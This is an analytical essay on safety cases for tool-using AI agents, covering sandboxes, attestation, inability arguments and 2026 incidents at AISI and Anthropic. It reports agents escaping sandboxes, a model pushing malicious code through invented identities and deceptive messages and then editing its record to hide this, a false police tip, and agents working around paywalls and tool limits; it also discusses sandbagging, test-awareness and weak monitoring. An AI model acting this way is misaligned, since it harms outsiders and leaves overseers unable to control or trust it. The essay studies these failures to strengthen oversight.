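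The summary is deliberately cautious. It records that the content influences a network transmission, but not whether the tool sends the content itself or only its length, so the client may refuse a fairly harmless report.

For a tool with no outside effects, the summary may be enough. One tool on the researchers' test server only produced plans, so a client could allow it under any policy. The text such a tool returns could still contain a prompt injection, so the agent would need flow rules or another defence.

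### Attestation: showing which code runs

The summary is useful only if the server runs the analysed code. Remote attestation can provide evidence of this. Typically, special hardware in the server's computer calculates a hash of the program and signs it with a protected key. The client checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the analysed program.

If the hashes match, the server is running the code that was analysed. Pinning a remote tool's definition could not show this. With attestation, a library could detect that a book-review service had replaced its program with one that also stores borrowers' searches.

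The client also needs a way to check that the analyser produced the summary, because a dishonest developer could write a reassuring one by hand and attach it to a genuine hash. A trusted party could run the analyser and sign the result, or the client could repeat the analysis if it had the code.

Attestation identifies a program but does not show that it is safe. If the approved program passes data to another company, the hash does not show what that company does with the data. The client has to rely on the list of effects to notice the transmission and on its policy to forbid it.

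### Results on one real server

Adam and colleagues built a prototype with an analyser, a sandbox library and a modified client for servers written in Rust. They did not list attestation among its parts, although they consider it necessary for the full design.

They tested three situations on one MCP server, each with an acceptable version and a harmful one:

- The agent saves an access key in the project folder, or in the wrong folder by mistake.
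- The user works on proprietary code with a server that has no usage tracking, or with one that reports usage without disclosing it.
- The agent publishes a project on GitHub that contains a harmless settings file, or one that contains an access key.

The researchers recorded sessions with two older Claude models and replayed the recordings under each kind of protection, so changes in the models' behaviour could not affect the comparison.

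| Protection | Acceptable sessions allowed | Harmful sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The large sandbox's fixed policy left the network open, so it did not stop either leak. Turning the network off would have stopped both but also kept the agent from publishing anything.

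Six sessions designed by the researchers can show that the mechanism works, but they give little idea of how often it would fail with other tools. The comparison also assumed a correct policy for each prompt. In practice, a person or a model would have to write each policy and notice, for example, that a settings file contained a secret key.

### What the design leaves out

The threat model, which lists the attacks a defence should withstand, treats the tool server and the language model as untrusted, and the user, the user's inputs and the policy as trusted. The design is meant to protect against a misled model and against a careless or confused developer whose description is wrong. It does not cover tampering with the server's computer, its operating system or the compiled program.

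This design covers many ordinary mistakes but is weaker against a skilled attacker who controls the server and might tamper with the machine or look for an effect that the analyser misses. A safety case could cite it more confidently as protection against undisclosed usage tracking than against deliberate malware.

Rust makes the analysis easier than many other languages. Many tools use Python or JavaScript, where an analyser would probably have to refuse more harmless calls. The prototype's analysis also stops when a tool starts a shell command, queries a database or calls a web service. For shell commands, the prototype uses a separate sandbox that keeps file changes temporary until it has checked them. This sandbox can limit network access to chosen sites, but it may not be able to allow reading a post while blocking publishing one, because both may use the same site.

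The prototype does not undo earlier effects when it blocks a later step. Suppose an agent deletes an old booking, then loses permission to contact the site where it meant to make a new one. The user is left without a booking even though the sandbox enforced its rules. Adam and colleagues suggest grouping such steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. This would be difficult if one step had already sent an email or paid a stranger.

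Finally, the design depends on the tool's developer to supply a summary of its effects, and an agent that finds a new tool today will rarely receive one. Without a summary, the client could refuse the tool or assume that it can do anything, and under a strict policy either choice would have much the same result. The design could let agents use unfamiliar tools more freely, but only if many developers adopted it.

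### Remote services and permitted combinations

When a tool runs on another company's computers, a local sandbox can control what the agent sends but not what the service does afterwards. For example, cutting off a local program's internet access doesn't restrict a service that already has the data. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* therefore advises developers to set network rules based on where each tool connection runs.

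Anthropic recommends first trying remote tools from outside its reviewed directory with fake data, in an environment where they can do little damage. This can reveal obvious problems, but the provider may change the tool later, and a hostile provider could behave well until it recognised real customers. If the agent needs to send a real address for a delivery, someone still has to accept the risk that the service misuses the address.

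Permitted actions can cause harm in combination even when every tool runs locally. Adam and colleagues observed Claude Haiku 4.5 copy a settings file containing a secret key into a project and then publish the project on GitHub. The user had asked for both steps, and each was acceptable in other circumstances. A sandbox that applied the same policy to each step separately would have allowed the leak.

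The Brown prototype can change its policy between the two calls. Once it has information about the key, it can turn off network access for the second call, or hide the settings file so that the rest of the project still goes to GitHub. A data-flow system could carry the same information in a tag on the file.

### Evidence that a sandbox is isolated

The chance that an agent gets past a sandbox depends on whether the sandbox has a gap and on whether the agent uses it:

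P(outside access) = P(gap) × P(agent uses it | gap)

Anthropic measured something close to the second factor by giving models a deliberately weakened sandbox. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside:

| Model | Scenarios with outside use |
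|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is a large improvement. If one session in 100 had a similar gap and the models behaved as they did in the test, Mythos 5 would use outside files or credentials in about 390 of 100,000 sessions, compared with 31 for Mythos 5.2. Claude Fable 5.2, which is available to all users, has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

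However, Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Suppose, for example, the model suspected a test in 80% of scenarios and never used outside access in those. The rate in the other 20% would then be 3.1% / 0.2 = 15.5%. Nobody has shown that suspicion has such a strong effect, but a developer should not treat 3.1% as an upper limit for real work.

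A safety case can't assume that a sandbox is isolated, so it needs separate evidence for the first factor, the chance of a gap. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in a sandbox to read files beyond its environment, which Anthropic rated as low in severity. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI models left an isolated test environment in July 2026. A simple setup error can also create a gap. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one that connected supposedly offline tests to the internet.

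A developer can start testing a sandbox by trying forbidden actions from inside it, such as writing to another folder or contacting a blocked site. In Claude Code, the agent has to run these checks, because commands that the user types usually run outside the sandbox. Codex has a command that runs a chosen program under its sandbox restrictions. These checks can catch a wrong setting, but finding unknown weaknesses takes skilled people or capable models that try to get out.

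The developer also needs to test what happens when the sandbox fails to start. By default, Claude Code then runs commands without a sandbox. An administrator can make it stop instead, and can separately prevent Claude from retrying failed commands outside the sandbox. A safety case that depends on the sandbox should require both settings and include a test in which a component the sandbox needs is missing.

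Strong isolation can make monitoring harder. Cowork's virtual machine kept out the security software that companies use to watch for attacks on their computers. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that these logs are not the same as live monitoring.

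## Agents with internet access: the 2026 incidents at AISI and Anthropic

A sandbox gives outsiders little protection if the programs inside it can contact the whole internet. Developers often give agents this access through a general-purpose tool, such as a web browser or a shell (which runs typed commands). An agent with only these two tools can still send messages, open accounts, publish code and use almost any service that accepts requests from the public.

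One entry allows a practically unlimited number of actions. Using only letters and spaces, an agent can write 27²⁰⁰ ≈ 10²⁸⁶ different messages in a 200-character form field. A reviewer could check every line of the browser's code and still not know which message an agent will send or to whom.

In 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, both disclosed that agents had used internet access in ways nobody had approved.

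### Nineteen unsanctioned actions in an AISI test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026. The agents worked in simulated networks on tasks such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave them open internet access so they could download tools. It also turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do.

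In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts nine of these runs down to its own model, Claude Mythos 5:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

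The rate was 21% of runs for Mythos 5, 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the other five models. The zero is weak evidence because those five models had only 44 runs between them. Even if all five behave alike, that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%.

That calculation also assumes that the runs were independent, and they were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and used accounts and files that the first agent had left behind. During a task, they had gained tools that were not on anyone's list.

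Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by Mythos 5. The agent apparently mistook a public open-source project for part of the exercise and tried to add malicious code to it. It invented identities to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, sent deceptive messages to real people and planted instructions for other people's AI agents. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

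The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. According to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes, a suspicious member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. Nothing had been monitoring the agents' actions as they worked.

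### The argument behind the test

AISI's account implies a safety argument with roughly these premises:

1. The agents will keep to the exercise, because their developers have trained them to behave well.
2. If an agent does go further, monitoring will catch it in time.
3. The virtual machine will keep the agents away from systems outside the exercise.

The first premise turned out to be false. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI was not sure that models with such training needed the instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, since agents also went out of scope in runs where they had everything they needed.

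The second premise held only in part, because the alert came up to three days late.

The third was true of AISI's own systems, which no agent attacked, but never of everyone else's. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so *R*, the set of things the sandbox let a program reach, included every public website, and the worst possible harm *D*(*R*) had no useful limit. Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open network and the disabled filters.

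AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The tools had not changed, but a more capable model could do more with them. A safety case for an agent with a browser or a shell therefore needs a new review when the model changes, even if the tools stay the same.

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run and revised how it designs them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of the work. Internet access is no longer granted by default, and staff must justify it for each evaluation.

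### Whether a clearer instruction would have been enough

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI tested how the model would have responded to better information about the maintainer. They started from a summary of the agent's work just before it submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue. Another program simulated the results of every tool call, so nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they asked the model what it thought of the attack.

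With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions.

The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%), though with so few samples the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. The prohibition made a large difference, but a safety case cannot assume the model will always obey it. Developers would normally put such a rule in the main instructions, where the model might follow it more reliably than in a summary.

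Mythos 5 was not the only model whose actions contradicted its answers. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. A developer who asks a model whether an action is allowed, and gets the right answer, therefore learns little about what the model will do thirty hours into a difficult task.

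Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises evaluators to tell a model that it should not use the internet, rather than that it has no internet access. In three incidents that Anthropic had reported in July, the models were told they had no access, but a setup error gave them access. Anthropic believes the false statement may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it found were real.

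### Anthropic's October report

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed four further kinds of action:

- exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
- getting around limits on the agent's own tool for fetching web pages.

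Some of the cases involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal. It attributes most of the behaviour to what it calls persistence, meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the best-known case, which involved no such obstacle. In an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and submitted a message through the page's police tip form. The message claimed to recall someone in the area who matched the description, although the site contained no description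 of the perpetrator.

The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them.

The implied safety argument was that Claude would follow its instructions and that anything they allowed would be harmless. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. Claude may well have obeyed every rule. If so, the argument failed because the instructions allowed harmful actions.

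Write *B* for everything an agent can do with a browser and *F* for the actions that its instructions forbid. The agent may then do anything in:

*B* \ *F*

Everything in *B* that is not in *F* is permitted. Here *F* contained five kinds of action and *B* was practically unlimited, so adding one more prohibition, or dozens more, would still leave most of *B* permitted.

The cases of restricted data contradicted a different premise, that an agent would stop when it met a barrier. Claude went around the limits that were in place.

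Outsiders supplied the last safeguard in both disclosures. A maintainer rejected the malicious code, and the tip line's spam filtering stopped the false tip. Neither AISI nor Anthropic controlled these safeguards or knew how well they worked, so a safety case could not have counted them as protection.

### What late detection does to a clean record

Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. According to news reports, Anthropic called the police on 7 October, but Anthropic gives the date as 8 October. The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

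An earlier incident, in January 2026, took even longer to find. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real system during a cyber evaluation. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents of this type, but the search missed the set that contained this one, and Anthropic didn't find the incident until August.

| Incident | When it happened | When the organisation noticed | Delay |
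|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber exercise | From 25 July | 28 July | Up to 3 days |
| False tip to the police | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |
| Unauthorised access by an early Opus 4.6 | January | August | About 7 months |

Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. On 9 September, it reported finding no other case as severe as the four it already knew about. The police tip, discovered nearly three weeks later, illustrates that a search can support a claim only about the kind of incident it was designed to find.

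Organisations that an agent breaks into may not notice either. According to Fortune (2026), none of the organisations affected by the incidents that Anthropic reported in July had detected the intrusions before hearing from the company. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that an agent has behaved well.

Late detection weakens a safety case in two ways. If incidents take up to seven months to surface, a clean record says almost nothing about the last seven months, which may be the whole life of the current model. Incomplete detection also loosens the statistical limit. Suppose that monitoring catches a share *p* of bad sessions and has caught none in *n* sessions. The highest rate of bad sessions compatible with this result is then roughly:

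3 / (*p* × *n*)

The library in the earlier examples ran 3,000 test sessions without seeing a disclosure, which gave a limit of one in a thousand. If staff had read only a tenth of the transcripts, the limit would have been one in a hundred. If they had also overlooked half of the disclosures in the transcripts they read, it would have been one in fifty.

Anthropic acknowledged in August that, for most evaluations, it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact. Review or monitoring may also be least likely to catch the cases that matter most. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look justified.

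Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's new tools blocked every case in the October report when the company tested them. Those cases were already known, so the result is weak evidence that the tools would block unfamiliar ones. Switching off internet access supports a much stronger claim because it does not rely on the monitor.

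### Whether the incidents apply to products

Both organisations warn against reading too much into tests. The configurations AISI used are not on sale, and it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its earlier incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Cyber exercises also encourage an agent to look for ways around obstacles. For these reasons, the 21% rate for Mythos 5 would be a poor estimate for a shopping assistant.

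The objection is weaker against the October report, because the report also covers internal use. An Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 for a statistics project when the model queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. The police tip did come from a test, but the task was ordinary web browsing, and neither case began with an instruction to attack anything.

These actions were much less serious than an attempt to spread malicious code, and individual cases don't establish how often an agent misbehaves in everyday work. A developer could still reasonably argue that a product's filters and ordinary tasks make a severe attack unlikely. But the internal case undermines the claim that, outside a test, an agent will stop when it meets a restriction. Järviniemi and colleagues add that a model's behavior shouldn't be dismissed because the model believes it is in a simulation,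 since some models express the same belief in real deployments.

### Dividing the browser into effects

AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. For an agent with a browser, this means replacing the browser's single entry on the tool list with a separate permission for each kind of effect, such as reading a page, submitting a form, signing in or publishing a file. Software outside the model would enforce these permissions.

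A block on submitting forms would have stopped the false tip, even with gaps in the agent's instructions. It might not have stopped the query to the state agency's database, because software may be unable to distinguish a request for restricted data from ordinary reading. To prevent such queries, the agent should be limited to data sources the researcher has chosen, similar to the limit on destinations in Chrome.

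Such limits would have been harder to apply in AISI's exercise. Real attackers have internet access, so keeping the agents offline with a prepared collection of tools would have shown less about what the models could do for an attacker. AISI is instead building finer network controls that should keep the exercises realistic, and it will have to show that the models it is testing cannot get around them.

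## Catastrophic risk: arguing that a model lacks the capability

For the most severe harms, such as large cyberattacks or biological weapons, AI laboratories have mostly relied on inability arguments, which claim that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. These arguments do not need a sandbox, a monitor or good behaviour from the model, but they do depend on the tool list, because what a model can do always depends on the tools it has.

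Buhl and colleagues sketch an inability argument as a set of capability red lines, each with evidence that the model has not crossed it. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) develop an inability argument for cyberattacks in detail in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They distinguish inability arguments from control arguments, in which safeguards prevent the harm, and from trustworthiness arguments, in which the model could cause the harm but reliably behaves well.

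### The cyber template

The template leads from a broad objective down to test scores:

1. The developer sets out to show that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues express this limit in words because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably.
2. The developer divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Tests cover the conventional attacks. For novel attacks, the developer monitors the model after release and prepares to revise the safety case or take the model offline.
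3. For conventional attacks, the developer writes threat models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer tests at least the easiest threat models, because a model that cannot help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones.
4. The developer chooses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that stand in for the real attack. Here they are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the participant has to find a piece of text hidden in a practice system.
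5. Experiments or expert estimates establish how well people of different skill levels do on these tasks with only internet search to help them. The model crosses the threshold if it raises the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".
6. The developer runs the tests and argues that they brought out the model's full ability.
7. If every score is below its threshold, the developer concludes that the model cannot give this attacker dangerous help.

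This conclusion is only as reliable as the proxy tasks it rests on. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators may have commercial reasons to choose tasks the model does badly on. A low score can also mean that the evaluators did not try hard enough or that the model was sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). In 2024 they thought existing models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a separate claim about harm from it.

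In step 6, for the most demanding version of the test, evaluators give the model tools such as a web browser, build agent software around it and fine-tune it on relevant examples. They continue until more effort brings little improvement, and watch public leaderboards for enhancements they have missed.

### Why a test with today's tools gives no upper bound

Write *V*(*A*) for the best result that anyone could achieve using the model with the approved tools *A*. As before, *U*ₜ contains the tools that have appeared since approval. A user can always ignore a new tool, so the best result cannot get worse. The evaluators' score *m*(*A*) cannot exceed the best possible result either, which gives:

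*m*(*A*) ≤ *V*(*A*) ≤ *V*(*A* ∪ *U*ₜ)

The safety claim requires an upper limit on the last quantity, but the test gives only a lower limit. Thorough testing can bring *m*(*A*) close to *V*(*A*), but it cannot show how much a later tool would raise the result.

Extra tools can distract an ordinary agent, but this does little to reduce the risk of misuse, because an attacker can remove the distracting tools and keep the useful one.

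Suppose that a harmful project has four steps, that a failure at any step ends it, and that the developer accepts at most a 1% chance of success overall. If the chances at each step multiply, the results might be:

| Step | Success with approved tools | Success with one new tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 70% |
| 4 | 90% | 90% |
| Whole project | 0.06% | 45% |

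The model passes the original test easily. Then a company publishes a tool for legitimate industrial customers that does the kind of work step 3 requires. The overall chance of success rises 700-fold, although the model hasn't changed and the tool might well pass a review on its own.

Testing only the easiest attacks has a similar weakness, because a specialised tool could make one difficult attack feasible without changing the model's score on any of the easier ones.

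### Testing with stronger tools and leaving a margin

Evaluators can test the effect of tools that do not exist yet by giving the model a correct answer to the step it fails. A human expert could supply that answer. In the example, a perfect step 3 would raise overall success to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 65%. That is the most any tool could achieve by improving step 3 alone, and it is far above the 1% limit. A perfect answer to any other single step would leave success below 0.1%. The developer then knows that the inability claim depends on the absence of one particular kind of tool, and can watch for it. This method might miss a new tool that lets the model cause the same harm through different steps.

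Goemans and colleagues also recommend conservative thresholds, so that a moderate improvement after release does not make the model dangerous. This safety margin suits gradual progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If a dangerous ability grew at the same rate, an eightfold margin would last three doublings, or about 11 months. But the project in the example started with a 15-fold margin, and a single tool used it all up at once.

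A developer can also decide beforehand which events require a new test. Goemans and colleagues include a protocol for revising the safety case when circumstances change, but they apply it only to novel attacks. A tool that makes a familiar attack easier falls under the part of the safety case that covers conventional attacks, where the main evidence is a test that has already finished. The developer would need triggers for retesting there too, such as the arrival of a new class of tool. An agent can adopt a tool in seconds and a serious capability test takes much longer, so the agent's software would have to block that class until the results were in. Some of the tests could be agreed in advance, as with the FDA's plans for medical devices.

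The remaining fix is to keep the agent away from dangerous classes of tool, such as those that operate laboratory equipment. This works well if the developer runs the agent and the worry is an accident or a misbehaving model, but poorly against a malicious user who builds an agent around the model and chooses the tools. The developer sees the tool definitions in each request and can refuse suspicious ones, but the user can describe a tool falsely, or run it separately and paste in the result. If the model is available to download, the developer doesn't see the requests at all. Goemans and colleagues note that nobody can effectively take such a model offline, so its safety case needs more foresight.

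### What laboratories' frameworks require

Laboratories set capability thresholds, and the response to crossing them, in safety frameworks that partly account for tools and other improvements. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defined its highest cyber threshold partly by what a "tool-augmented" model can do. It also applied to significant new features that made an earlier capabilities report out of date. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a new assessment once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. A developer could count new tools under either policy, but neither was designed for a tool that an agent finds halfway through a task.

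Anthropic has since replaced that policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance of safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The dispute matters for agents that find new tools because a rule that triggers retesting offers little protection if a bad result has no fixed consequence.

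Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, and the one from August 2026 covers February to July. If these reports were the only check, a tool released in August could go unexamined for months.

According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests found significant progress in cybersecurity and in coding as an agent. Mowshowitz, in *AI #181*, reports that OpenAI classified the model as "Critical" in cybersecurity and still planned a wide release. On cyberattacks, an inability argument could no longer support that release, whatever tools the model had. OpenAI needed to show that its safeguards would hold or that the model would refuse.

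### How tools change a model's behaviour

Many tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests use only conversation. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tests whether a model that follows a rule in conversation also follows it when it can act.

They simulated a bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting larger payments to get around it. Two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, received the same requests and rules in three settings. In one, they had no tools. In the other two, they had tools for making transfers and writing logs, and the bank's software let forbidden transfers through in one setting and blocked them in the other. There were 50 requests in each of five categories, for a total of 1,500 runs.

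Some requests were plain, and others described the transfer as an internal correction, required arithmetic, claimed special authority or mentioned an emergency, but none was an attack. The table shows how often the models broke the rules, which meant recommending something forbidden when they had no tools and attempting or completing a forbidden transfer when they did.

| Request | Llama, no tools | Llama, tools | Mistral, no tools | Mistral, tools |
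|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Ambiguous | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Arithmetic | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

In one example, a model without tools correctly refused a request to move $2,000. When it had tools, it made two transfers of $1,000.

Tools did not always make models break the rules more often. Mistral followed the rules perfectly on plain requests in every setting, and it did no worse with tools in emergencies. But Llama broke the rules in most plain requests once it could act, which its perfect record in conversation did not predict.

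Yu and colleagues also report that Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of arithmetic cases but completed them in only 41%. They infer that safeguards can hide a model's bad intentions. But the gap may simply reflect the test's design. The software blocked forbidden transfers in half of the runs with tools, so a model that attempted them equally often in blocked and unblocked runs would complete half of its attempts. Developers should count blocked attempts in any case, because a new tool might let the model get around the block.

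Both models are old, and today's best models would probably respect a simple spending limit far more often. But in experiments after its July incident, AISI found a similar gap between words and actions in much newer models. The bank experiment compared having no tools with having two, so it cannot show what adding a third would do. It does give developers good reason to repeat behavioural tests with tools present, and again when an agent gains a new kind of power, such as the ability to spend money.

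### When low risk depends on limited ability

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much a favourable conclusion can depend on what models cannot yet do. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Much of it came from a survey of the model's use within Anthropic that had too few participants and questions that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before fully automating it.

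METR accepted the conclusion anyway. Its own tests had since indicated that the model couldn't do such work in key fields, and there were no public reports of the model automating any of those fields. The tests are stronger evidence than the lack of reports, since the incidents of 2026 show that an event can go unreported for a long time.

Anthropic's August report also covers misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The first claim in the argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without being noticed. Anthropic acknowledges that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes and change suddenly as models grow. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

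In October, METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared in the internal version of the report but not the public one also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version.

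A simple model shows why this kind of reassurance fades:

P(catastrophe) = P(able) × P(tries | able) × P(safeguards fail | tries)

If the three factors are 1%, 10% and 20%, their product is 0.02%. If a better model or a new tool raises the first factor to 50%, the product rises to 1%, even though the model is just as trustworthy and the safeguards are just as strong. Anthropic would then need strong evidence about the other two factors, the part of its case that Jurkovic and colleagues found least convincing.

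Evidence about the first factor is also getting harder to collect. According to the blog post on the August report, models now score near the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research. A test that a model passes cannot show that the model lacks the ability. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An early warning is supposed to leave time to prepare, and much of that time is lost if the warning is recognised four months late.

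### A critique from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that safety cases for frontier AI rely on the reputation of older safety cases but use too little of their method. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. Frontier AI developers typically start a safety case when the model is finished, and argue that the model is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues worry that such safety cases could become paper exercises.

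They also criticize the cyber template because its claim about novel attacks is followed directly by a list of evidence, with no argument for why monitoring and emergency plans would make the risk acceptable. They want developers to consider hazards from before training begins until the model is retired. One option is to change the training so that the model learns less about weapons.

Part of this advice suits open tool lists well. A developer planning for future tools at the design stage can build in separate permissions for each kind of effect, but one who starts with the finished product can test only the tools that already exist. Leaving knowledge out of the model's training is less dependable, because a search tool could later supply it.

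The best reply to the critique is in Goemans and colleagues' earlier paper. They argue that older methods do not necessarily transfer to frontier AI, because the models are opaque and can take so many actions that nobody can be sure an analysis is complete. Aircraft engineers choose what each part is for, but nobody designs a model's individual abilities, so developers have to discover them by testing. The template also includes some work after release, and Goemans and colleagues present it as a proof of concept that should expose disagreements. It exposed this one because it sets out every step, which let Feakins and colleagues point to the missing argument. The reply justifies relying heavily on tests, but not leaving out the decisions made before and during training.

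In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) considers the science of losing control of AI too immature for outsiders to verify structured safety claims, and would rather have them investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as possible. For an inability argument, useful evidence would include which step of a dangerous task the model failed and which tools it had. An outsider who knew of a tool for that step could warn the developer. But if these details were published, attackers would also learn what to look for, so a developer might have to share them only with trusted evaluators.

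## A worked safety case for a purchasing agent

The developer of a purchasing agent has to argue that losses will be rare or small. The developer cannot use an inability argument, because an agent that spends money can cause a loss.

This example uses an invented company with 300 staff and a purchasing agent that buys office supplies. All numbers for the company are illustrative. Staff type requests such as "two boxes of printer paper for the third floor", and the agent compares prices and places orders. It has five reviewed tools, which read requests, search a catalogue, check the budget, place orders and message the office manager. Suppliers also offer tools, such as "get_bulk_price", and the agent may use one that it first finds during a task. These tools run on the suppliers' computers, and every call passes through a gateway that the company controls.

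### How Assurance 2.0 builds an argument

Assurance 2.0 is a strict method for writing safety cases, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, proposed for systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants. It uses claims, arguments and evidence, but allows only five kinds of step:

- Concretion makes a vague claim precise.
- Decomposition splits a claim into sub-claims.
- Substitution replaces a claim with a related one that is easier to support.
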